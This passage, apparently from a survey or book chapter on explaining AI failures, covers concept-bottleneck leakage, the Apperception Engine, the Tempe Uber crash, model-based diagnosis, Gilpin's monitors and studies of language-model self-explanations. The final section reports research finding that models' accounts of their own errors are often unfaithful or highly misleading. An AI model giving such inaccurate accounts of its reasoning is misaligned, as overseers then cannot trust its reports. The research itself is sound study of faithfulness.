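The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that feature scores can carry information beyond what the features' names describe. Suppose a network gives "yellow bill" a score of 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for another. A person would take both to mean "yes", but the label rule can use the difference to tell the species apart. The label would then depend on more than the named features.

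Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures it for each feature as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where c is the feature's true value, ĉ is the model's score and y is the label. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. Leakage is above zero when the score reveals more about the label than the true feature does.

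A low figure is not always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained each design once and reports a similar measure of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.108 for a design called ProbCBM and 0.002 for one called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its features, so there is little reason for extra information to collect in them. Its features may be accurate and still explain nothing about the label.

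A model can be highly accurate even if its features are meaningless. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two arbitrary "features" have the scores s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂. Since z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/2, a linear classifier can do anything with the scores that it could do with the embedding. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states the general result that if classes are linearly separable in an embedding of d numbers, a number of random features proportional to d will very probably keep them separable. The paper proposes a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own short list of features, which multiplies the number of random features needed by the number of decisions. This makes it harder for meaningless features to succeed, but it doesn't show that the chosen features mean what they are called.

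Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, provide the most direct evidence that leakage matters in practice. They trained classifiers using only the features that annotators had recorded for each bird photograph. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and a yes/no label omits shades of colour that a network can use.

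Much of the extra information comes from the rest of the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each feature score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail features often relied on the bird's head. In another design, which stores a list of numbers for each feature, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the feature's score.

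The bird labels encourage a network to infer features from the species. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same features, so a bird from a red-legged species is labelled as having red legs even when its legs are out of view. These labels match the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network that predicted only what was visible should therefore differ from them on roughly 18% of features, yet Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks differed on only about 3%. The bottlenecks were probably inferring some features from the species, although they are designed to identify the species from the features.

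This weakens the test with bird A. If the score for "yellow bill" measures how much the whole bird looks like a yellow-billed cuckoo, setting it to zero will still change the label. The score does cause the error in that case, but it would be wrong to say that the model misread the bill.

One reply is to round every score to yes or no, which removes differences like the one between 0.90 and 0.95. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc fix. Rounded scores can also still act as a code for the species, since eight yes/no features have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own.

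A different reply is that some leakage is useful. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that an incomplete list of features may need to carry extra information for the model to be accurate and respond well to corrections. They agree, provided one knows where the information comes from. This is a good defence of the model's accuracy, but the extra information could also cause an error, and the list of features would not show that cause.

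### The Apperception Engine

A more ambitious design makes the system's whole interpretation readable, including which objects it takes to exist and what laws they follow. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built the Apperception Engine to do this for sequences of sensor readings (*Making sense of sensory input*, 2019). Its input is a series of simple facts, such as "sensor a is on at step 3", and may be incomplete. Its output is a theory with four parts: the kinds of objects and properties that exist, the facts at the start, the rules, and constraints such as "every sensor is either on or off". Some rules apply within a single moment, and others determine what happens next.

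Running the theory from its starting facts has to reproduce every reading. The theory also has to meet four conditions of "unity":

- **Spatial:** a chain of relations connects any two objects.
- **Conceptual:** every property or relation belongs to a constraint, so that "on" excludes "off", for example.
- **Static:** the facts at each moment satisfy all the constraints and the rules for that moment.
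- **Temporal:** causal rules link each moment to the next.

Many theories can meet these conditions, so the engine gives each one a score that roughly reflects its length and searches for the lowest. In one example, two sensors switch on and off in a repeating pattern. One theory gives each sensor three internal states and scores 16. Another has the sensors moving between black and white cells and scores 17. The engine selects a third theory, which scores 12 and adds an unseen third sensor that passes its state to its neighbour. If no such sensor existed, the mistake would be an object that anyone could find in the theory.

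A system can also err by adopting the wrong rule. The letters a, b, b, c, c could begin a series of growing groups (a, then bb, then ccc) or overlapping pairs (ab, bc, cd). If the groups were right but the system adopted the pairs, it would predict d next instead of c, and its rules would show why.

In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) hid the last step of each sequence and counted a prediction as correct only if every sensor's value was right. Their table separates the cases where the engine found a wrong theory from those where it found none within its limits of time and memory.

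| Type of sequence | Number | Correct | Wrong theory | No theory found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch by fixed rules | 256 | 97.3% | 7 | 0 |
| Drum rhythms and simple tunes | 30 | 73.3% | 0 | 8 |
| Letter puzzles | 30 | 76.7% | 3 | 4 |

It also solved 85% of 20 tasks that combined light and touch sensors and 90% of 20 tasks in which moving objects hid one another. Small neural networks did far worse on the sequences in the table, getting at most 19% right, but they had to learn from one short sequence each, which is hard for them. Removing the conceptual condition reduced accuracy to under 7% on all three types. Removing the spatial one made little or no difference, so that condition seems much less important than Evans and colleagues suggest.

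The engine derives its predictions from its theory, so the theory can't be a plausible explanation made up afterwards. Readers still have to interpret the theory, because the engine gives the properties it invents names like p₁ and q₂. In one tune, p₁ turned out to mean that a note was being pressed.

### Why the engine has not scaled to photographs

The original engine needed input that had already been divided into facts, and each sequence held less than 300 bits. *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) added a neural network to process images. In one test, the engine received pictures of handwritten digits in the order 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1. The network rated the last picture as more likely a 6 than a 1, but gave the engine both possibilities. The engine chose 1 because the simplest theory has a 1 on either side of a number that keeps rising.

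This resembles Klein's account of how people use a frame to interpret data, and it carries the same risk. If the last digit really had been a 6, the engine might have explained it away, like the driver who bends the map. But its record would show the rejected 6 and the rule that led to the rejection, though not why the picture was ambiguous to the network.

The engine can also learn the network's weights and the theory together, but this makes the search much harder. Evans and colleagues tried it on Sokoban, a game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The images were 20 by 20 black-and-white pixels, the researchers supplied the grid lines, and each run had 48 hours. For three of ten game sequences, the engine produced a theory that predicted the remaining steps perfectly, and one of those theories was correct for every possible Sokoban map. A small 224 by 224 photograph has about 125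 times as many pixels, is in colour, and has no grid lines. Street scenes also lack the short, exact laws that make Sokoban learnable from a few steps.

When the network divides the input wrongly, the theory can become useless. In another test, the researchers made the system split a string of 0s and 1s into pieces of the wrong length. The system put every piece in one category and produced a theory in which nothing ever changes. A reader could see at once that this was wrong, but would have to look outside the theory to find out why.

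### Compared with explanations added afterwards

Probes can find features that a finished network doesn't use. Koh and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how to change one feature alone in such a network, such as "narrow joint space" in an X-ray model, to see whether the grade changes. In a bottleneck, anyone can run this test by changing the feature's score. The conceptual counterfactuals described earlier allow such changes in a finished network, but they depend on directions that probes found afterwards. The bottleneck's features were also more accurate on the X-rays, where the labels describe individual images, with an average error of 0.53 compared with 0.68 for probes on an ordinary network.

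Named features can also prevent some errors. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each feature, so a feature appears against several backgrounds and is less likely to become tied to one. But 48% is a high error rate, and the bottleneck's feature errors had roughly doubled, so the background still influenced it.

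The steps that a readable model shows are certain to affect its answer, provided no information bypasses them. But a step may not measure what its name suggests, so someone has to test it with pictures, for example by covering a bird's bill and checking whether the model still reports the bill's shape. Readable models also need a task that people can break into named features or short rules, so they suit grading a knee X-ray better than answering any question about any picture. For such open-ended tasks, developers may have to keep the opaque model and put readable checks around it.

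## Explaining failures in systems with several parts

A driving system has several parts that can each misread the world. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect objects. A tracker follows each object over time, and a planner predicts where the objects will go and decides what the car should do. An explanation of one part can be true without explaining why the system failed, because the failure may depend on what the next part did with that part's output.

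### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. It based its first label on radar data and the rest on lidar data.

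| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
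| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. The goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the system ignored the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. That is why the prediction returns to "stationary" at almost every change of label.

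A stable label might not have been enough for the system to predict that she would cross the road. At 3.9 seconds, the label had stayed the same long enough for the system to use her earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. The system would have had a better chance if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian. It didn't assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a path from their speed.

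About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. In such cases the system waited one second before acting, because Uber worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a video. After that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision.

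A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the delay mattered less than it seems. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and Uber had limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would still have hit her at about 30 to 35 miles per hour. With the limit raised to 20 metres per second squared each second, as Uber later did, it would have hit her at about 20 to 25 miles per hour. The delay and the limit therefore have to be tested together, like the snow and the coat in the husky example.

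Uber later simulated the crash with newer software. That version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This is some evidence that the faults in the old software caused the crash. But Uber had changed several things at once, including how the system combined sensor data and predicted paths, so the simulation doesn't show which changes were necessary.

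### What the perception model could have reported

A perception model could have described only a small part of this failure.

| What went wrong | Could the perception model have reported it? |
|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Yes, if it stored its earlier labels |
| No label was "pedestrian" | It could report the labels, but not that they were wrong |
| Each new label erased the object's history | No, this happened in path prediction |
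| The system did not expect people to cross there | No, this was also in path prediction |
| The car waited a second before acting | No, this was a rule for emergencies |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | No, this was a decision about the whole vehicle |
| The operator was looking at her phone | No, this was on a separate camera inside the car |

If the model had explained why it answered "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, it might have cited the wheels and frame. That explanation might well have been true, since the woman was pushing a bicycle. But it would have omitted that the answer was dangerous because the system predicted that a bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane.

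The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. It also criticised Uber for disabling Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. When a British testing centre reproduced the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

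The NTSB describes the effects of the changing labels but does not clearly explain why they changed. In one passage, it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the woman crossing away from a crosswalk, but elsewhere it says the system could identify pedestrians in such places and did not predict that they would cross. Finding out why the classifier labeled lidar data from a person with a bicycle as "vehicle" would require testing the classifier itself.

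### Finding the faulty part by logic

Model-based diagnosis is a method for finding which parts of a system could be at fault. Two papers from 1987 set out the theory. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter asks which components one must assume to be abnormal to explain the difference between what a system does and what it should do. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, by de Kleer and Williams, describes a program that works this out from the structure of a device and the function of each part.

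The method needs a description of how the system should behave (SD), a list of its components (COMPS) and a set of observations (OBS). A diagnosis is a set of components, D, for which these statements are consistent:

SD, OBS, "c is abnormal" for every c in D, and "c is normal" for every other c in COMPS

The set must also be minimal, which means that removing any component from it would bring back a contradiction.

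Take an invented car with a camera, a lidar and a planner. A normal sensor reports an obstacle exactly when there is one, and a normal planner brakes exactly when at least one sensor reports an obstacle. The lidar reports an obstacle, the camera reports a clear road, and the car doesn't brake. One can then check every set of suspects:

| Assumed abnormal | Consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | The sensors disagree, and the planner ignored the lidar |
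| Camera | No | The planner still ignored the lidar |
| Lidar | No | The planner should have braked even for a false report |
| Planner | No | The sensors still disagree |
| Camera and lidar | No | The planner still ignored the lidar |
| Camera and planner | Yes | There was an obstacle |
| Lidar and planner | Yes | There was no obstacle |
| All three | Yes | Not minimal |

There are two diagnoses, and both include the planner. A program can find them faster by looking for conflicts, which are sets of components that can't all be normal. Here the conflicts are {camera, lidar} and {planner}. Each diagnosis is a minimal set that includes at least one member of every conflict.

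More observations can help choose between the diagnoses. Suppose the car also has a radar that reports an obstacle. The diagnoses are now {camera, planner} and {lidar, radar, planner}. If each sensor fails independently 1% of the time, it is 99 times as likely that only the camera failed as that only the lidar and radar failed. But if a single cause, such as a metal sign beside the road, can mislead both the lidar and the radar, the second diagnosis is more likely than that ratio implies.

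Diagnosis compares a system with its description, so it can't find a mistake that is part of the description. If the engineers had designed the planner to brake only when both sensors report an obstacle, the planner would have behaved normally, and the diagnoses would have been {camera} and {lidar}. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, Uber's system was designed to erase an object's history whenever the object's label changed, so a diagnosis based on the system as built would have found no fault in the component that did this. To find that fault, someone would have had to write down what the car should do, such as "keep an object's earlier positions whatever its label".

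De Kleer and Williams tested their program on digital circuits, whose parts have exact specifications. A vision network has no comparable specification. A designer can state that a normal camera system reports an obstacle exactly when there is one, but the car has no independent way to check this. The method therefore depends on disagreement between sensors, and it can't detect a failure if both sensors miss a pedestrian. As with testing groups of possible causes, the search also requires a lot of computation when there are many components.

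Even a correct diagnosis only locates the error. "The camera was abnormal" could mean that the lens was dirty or that the classifier had not been trained on images of a person pushing a bicycle.

### Making the parts give reasons

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) develops a way for the parts of a machine to exchange reasons in a shared language. The thesis applies this to a simplified self-driving car with a vision system, a lidar system and a "tactics" system that covers braking, steering and power.

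The first step is to turn each part's output into short statements. The vision system already produces labels. For lidar, a program converts the distance readings into descriptions such as "large object, moving". Another summarises the tactics data in phrases such as "moving fast, straight ahead".

A reasonableness monitor then checks each part's statements against rules and commonsense knowledge, and explains its judgement. Suppose a vision system reports "a mailbox crossing the street". The monitor classes crossing as movement that requires something able to move itself. It looks up "mailbox" in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and finds that a mailbox is an object, so it judges the report unreasonable. If the vision system adds "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts the report, because a hurricane can move objects.

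When the monitors disagree, a component called the synthesizer decides which parts to trust by applying a list of priorities. Passenger safety comes first, followed by the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. It requires the car to keep a steady speed and direction and to have no threats around it, where an object x is a threat at moment s under this rule:

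threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) and near(x, s) and large(x, s)

The synthesizer arranges its reasons in an argument tree, with the claim that the passenger is safe at the top, the conditions for that claim below it, and the facts from each part at the bottom. A person can question the tree by changing a fact. For example, if the object had been stationary, it would no longer count as a threat, which would remove that objection to the claim. The answer is faithful to the synthesizer's reasoning because the synthesizer uses the same rules to reach its judgement. But it doesn't show why the lidar system reported a moving object.

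The rule also protects pedestrians only indirectly. A person with a bicycle counts as a threat to the passenger because the two together are large, but a small child might not.

### The simulated crash

Gilpin tested the design on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The monitor for the vision system flagged its labels as unreasonable, because one object can't be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. It advised giving the labels less weight, but not ignoring that something was there. The lidar monitor accepted the report of a large moving object. The synthesizer then recommended steering away and slowing down, and explained that the vision system was inconsistent but the lidar system had given a strong reason to avoid the object.

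This explanation is clear, but it doesn't match what happened in Tempe. Gilpin worked from the NTSB's preliminary report and took the changing labels to come from the vision system. In its final report, the NTSB attributed them to lidar, so the real system was predicting paths from unstable lidar labels. Gilpin's design might still have helped, because its lidar program uses distance readings instead of those labels, but the simulation didn't test this.

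Gilpin also had to supply some of the evidence by hand. The simulator couldn't show a person walking with a bicycle, so she altered the lidar data to match the bicycle's length and entered the changing vision labels herself. The test shows that the synthesizer can resolve this disagreement when given the right statements, but it doesn't show that real sensors would produce them.

The test also does not show that the advice would have prevented the crash, because Gilpin analysed the simulation's logs after the event. The real car had also planned to steer around the pedestrian, 1.5 seconds before impact, but within 0.3 seconds this had become impossible.

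### Planted errors and people's ratings

For a larger test, Gilpin planted errors in nuScenes, a set of driving recordings in which people have labelled the objects. She altered about half the objects in each frame, changing the label or recorded size of each. She kept the altered sizes within two standard deviations of normal, because larger changes would have been too easy to detect. The table shows averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

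| How the system handled the monitors' reports | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every error | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always favoured one part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Applied the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The synthesizer helped, but the same error rates would make it much less useful on a road. When half the objects had errors, the best version flagged about 9.6% of the correct ones and missed about 3.4% of the altered ones. If only 1 object in 100 had an error, then among 10,000 objects it would catch about 97 of the 100 errors but also raise about 950 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. False alarms are a practical problem, and were the reason Uber delayed its car's braking.

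The planted errors were also easier to explain than many real ones. When Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, the monitor flagged it as too tall for a cone. That is a good reason to reject the label, but Gilpin's swap caused the error, and the monitor had no way to identify that. Real detectors often confuse things of similar size, such as a pedestrian and a cyclist who has dismounted, and a size rule would miss many of those errors.

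Gilpin tested the monitors separately on 100 invented scene descriptions, and they misjudged 18. Fourteen mistakes came from ConceptNet and four from the sentence parser. In one case, the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and food as an animal. The explanation included the claim that a hamburger is an animal. Though absurd, this claim correctly describes the monitor's reasoning and shows a developer which link to remove.

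The monitor made no mistakes on 24 invented driving decisions. The test combined four traffic light states, three actions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so the rules could cover every case.

Gilpin also asked 100 people recruited online to rate how convincing 40 of the monitors' explanations were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. This is encouraging for the wording, but the ratings only measure plausibility. The participants couldn't check whether an explanation matched what a perception system had done, and they didn't compare the explanations with others.

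### The cost of writing the rules

Hand-written rules are the main limit on this approach. A developer has to describe the machine's structure, define a format for each part's output, write rules for what is reasonable and set the priorities. Some of this can be automated. Gilpin wrote a program that extracted 221 rules from the Massachusetts driver's handbook, but kept only 90 after filtering. Handbooks also leave out things their readers know, such as that mailboxes don't walk and what a pedestrian looks like.

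A monitor also accepts any error that is reasonable. A vehicle in the left lane is ordinary, so no commonsense rule would have rejected that label in Tempe. Only the changes from one label to another were suspicious. If the system had answered "vehicle" throughout, the monitor would probably have accepted the label. Gilpin notes a similar problem with image captions, which often describe a sensible scene that isn't the one in the picture.

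It is hard to measure how well these explanations work because there are few real failures to test them on. Public driving data came with carefully corrected labels, and Gilpin found no dataset that recorded failures across several parts of a vehicle. The evidence for the full design therefore consists mainly of one reconstructed crash and errors she inserted herself.

### Explaining a failure from the logs

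A system that keeps a log of its actions can also explain a failure afterwards. Gilpin built a program that does this using the messages that a car's electronic parts exchange. It picks out the periods in which something important changes, works out how they relate in time, and compares them with simple models of the car's mechanical parts and the forces on the car. In one example, it analyses the log of a simulated skid. Such explanations can draw on the known physics of the car, but there is no equally simple model of why a neural network confuses a pedestrian with a vehicle.

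In another experiment, a small robot car drove through 15 different sequences of cones while a program read its logs. As intended, the program wrote a new rule only when an error repeated. It also treated errors specified in advance as exceptions and left normal runs alone. This is a first step towards a robot that updates its own monitor. But Gilpin chose the errors in advance, and a repeated error may not have the cause that the new rule describes. For example, a robot that keeps hitting the same cone might have a badly aligned sensor or a faulty steering motor.

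In her 2023 position paper, Gilpin distinguishes an internal explanation, which gives the reasons for one part's behaviour, from a system explanation, which links those reasons into a mostly causal chain. She suggests adding layers for people's comments and for each part's confidence level. The paper presents no experiments, but the distinction shows that a useful log has to record both each part's outputs and the rule that connected one part's output to the next part's action, because the chain needs both.

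The Tempe investigators had each label and predicted path, and they learned from Uber how the system handled a change of label, so they could explain why the prediction kept returning to "stationary". To explain the labels themselves, the log would also have to include the classifier's exact input and version. Someone could then remove the bicycle from the lidar data, run the classifier again and see whether it recognised the pedestrian.

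## Systems that report on their own errors

Investigators had to work out what went wrong in Tempe from logs and from what Uber told them. A user can ask a language model why it made an error and get a fluent reply within seconds. Researchers call a model's own stated reason for an output a self-explanation. It is hard to find out whether that explanation has anything to do with what caused the error.

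### What happens when someone asks a model why

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, computing each piece from the text and pictures so far. Suppose a model is shown a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs, and the user asks why. The model writes whatever its training makes likely to come next, which doesn't require it to check how it arrived at "four". It may write "I assumed the dog had the usual number of legs" because that is what happened, or because such a reply fits the conversation. A different model given the same conversation could write the same sentence, even though it didn't produce the original answer.

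Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such replies involve real introspection. They argue that a model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, without information about how it made the prediction. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the prediction.

While a model explains why it misread a picture, it can still use the activations it computes for the picture and the original question, as long as both are still in the conversation. If those activations led to the wrong answer, some of the relevant information is available, so the argument about missing information is overstated. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that information, and the results may differ between models and between kinds of error.

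### Explaining a mistake after learning the truth

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested six models for a misjudgement that is easy to provoke. Three students had handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old wrote the most formal and cautious answer, and a 45-year-old wrote the most casual one, about ice hockey season tickets. The models had to match the answers to three labels giving the writers' age and sex, and state how confident they were.

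In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true labels and asked the model what had led to its choices. A program searched the replies for certain words, including any beginning with "stereotyp". The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come from sessions in which the models had no information about where the texts came from. The last column also covers sessions with some added context.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
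|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

Guessing would get 33% of the matches right. Only four of the 603 explanations blamed the texts or the set-up. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 108 of its 114 opened by thanking the user. In one, it acknowledged that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Yet it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own errors does not indicate how good its judgement is.

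DeepSeek's results show that accuracy and mentions of stereotypes don't always go together, but the table doesn't support a general rule. Among the other five models, the three most accurate mentioned stereotypes more often than the two least accurate, even though they had fewer mistakes to explain. The counts also include sessions in which the model matched every answer correctly, and they come from a word search, which can't distinguish admitting to stereotyping from denying it.

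DeepSeek's diagnosis that it took formal writing as a sign of age may well be true. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions without added context, as one would expect if the diagnosis were right. But DeepSeek had the true labels when it gave this explanation, and anyone who learns that a teenager wrote the formal answer can guess what went wrong without access to the process that produced the mistake. Before seeing the labels, models had justified the same choice by citing things like emotional maturity. To find out whether the formal style caused the error, someone would have to rewrite the teenager's answer in a casual style and run the models again.

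Lee tried telling models in advance that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek's went from 23% to 18%, a difference small enough to be chance. So DeepSeek could write the diagnosis afterwards, but being told a similar idea beforehand didn't measurably improve its accuracy. It had no chance to learn from its explanations, because every session started afresh. The experiment used only three short texts on one topic, so it can't show how often any of this happens.

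### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that if an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
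2. The researchers choose a similar case that differs in only one or two features, such as the patient's age. In most of the datasets, these are real cases.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

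normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the plain gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with a plain gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points and a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. However, about 6–15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictions were wrong.

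To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer can't.

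Models' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations in all five families, but the advantage was small. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across the families, other models' explanations produced 88–95% of the gain from a model's own explanations. Most of the gain therefore came from a reasonable account of the case that another capable model could have written.

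Predicting a model's behaviour is also different from explaining its errors. Suppose someone explained each "wolf" answer from the husky classifier by the animal's grey coat. If most of the grey animals in the collection stood in snow, this explanation would predict the classifier's answers fairly well, even though the classifier was responding to the snow and not the coat. Conversely, if a smudge made a model misread one picture, a true report of the smudge would hardly help anyone predict the model's answers to clean pictures.

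The test also treats right and wrong answers alike. An explanation can correctly describe which symptoms strongly affect a model's answers without showing why its answer for a particular patient was wrong.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models for something closer to a causal explanation. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, and then made the smallest edit that it predicted would change its own answer. The researchers fed the edited text back to see whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

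Success is weak evidence of self-knowledge, though, because changing "dreadful" to "delightful" in a review would change almost any classifier's answer. A model can succeed just by making the review resemble a typical positive one. When Kalyvas and colleagues prompted the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible, since the edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but less faithful, since the edits changed the answer less often.

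### Reports that change with the wording

If a model's report describes what is happening inside it, irrelevant wording elsewhere in the prompt shouldn't change the report. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this by having four models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models also had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

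The models could use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning them to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although no run succeeded at the task. A tool with a neutral description lowered the ratings by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's message neutral, the ratings fell about as much as before. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4.

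The models may have written whatever fitted the tool's description, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, like a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill. Szeider notes that the experiment can't distinguish between the two, but argues that either way the ratings are an unreliable sign of how the task is going. One might object that the models had to rate their distress rather than their progress, and nobody knows what the right rating would have been.

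These were also ratings of a state rather than explanations of errors, but such explanations may have the same weakness. A vision system that attributes its mistakes to an unclear image might stop doing so after it runs a tool called "lens cleaner", even if the image doesn't change. A developer could test for this by showing the system the same pictures with and without the tool.

### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

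If models don't report causes reliably, developers can try to train them to. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning a factor only if that factor changed its answer. One of their examples shows how this works:

1. **Get an answer.** The model reads: "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report." Asked why, it chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit".
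2. **Change one factor.** The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly stayed late", and ask again.
3. **Compare the answers.** If the model now chooses "to take credit", the word caused the change, because nothing else was different.
4. **Get an explanation.** The model explains its second answer, and a program checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word.
5. **Reward agreement.** The model gets a reward of 1 or 0, as in the table below, and the training makes rewarded explanations more likely.

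| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The word changed nothing | 0 | 1 |

The inserted word changed the answer in half the training examples. A model that always mentioned the word, or never did, would therefore earn only half the possible reward.

Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. When the inserted words were random, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. They also inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and reported correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. Those two figures need confirming, because the paper gives the same figures for a different training method.

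Another method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this for random words, with correlations of about 0.55, but their written explanations still tended to leave out the words that had influenced them.

The program that assigns the rewards looks for the word and doesn't check what the explanation claims about it, so "the word 'secretly' made no difference" would apparently count as a mention. The researchers also determined which words were influential before training began and didn't update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels rather than from better explanations.

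The method also inherits the problem of two sufficient causes. If the story already makes it clear that Jordan wants credit, adding "secretly" changes nothing, so the training rewards the model for leaving the word out, even though it would have been enough on its own.

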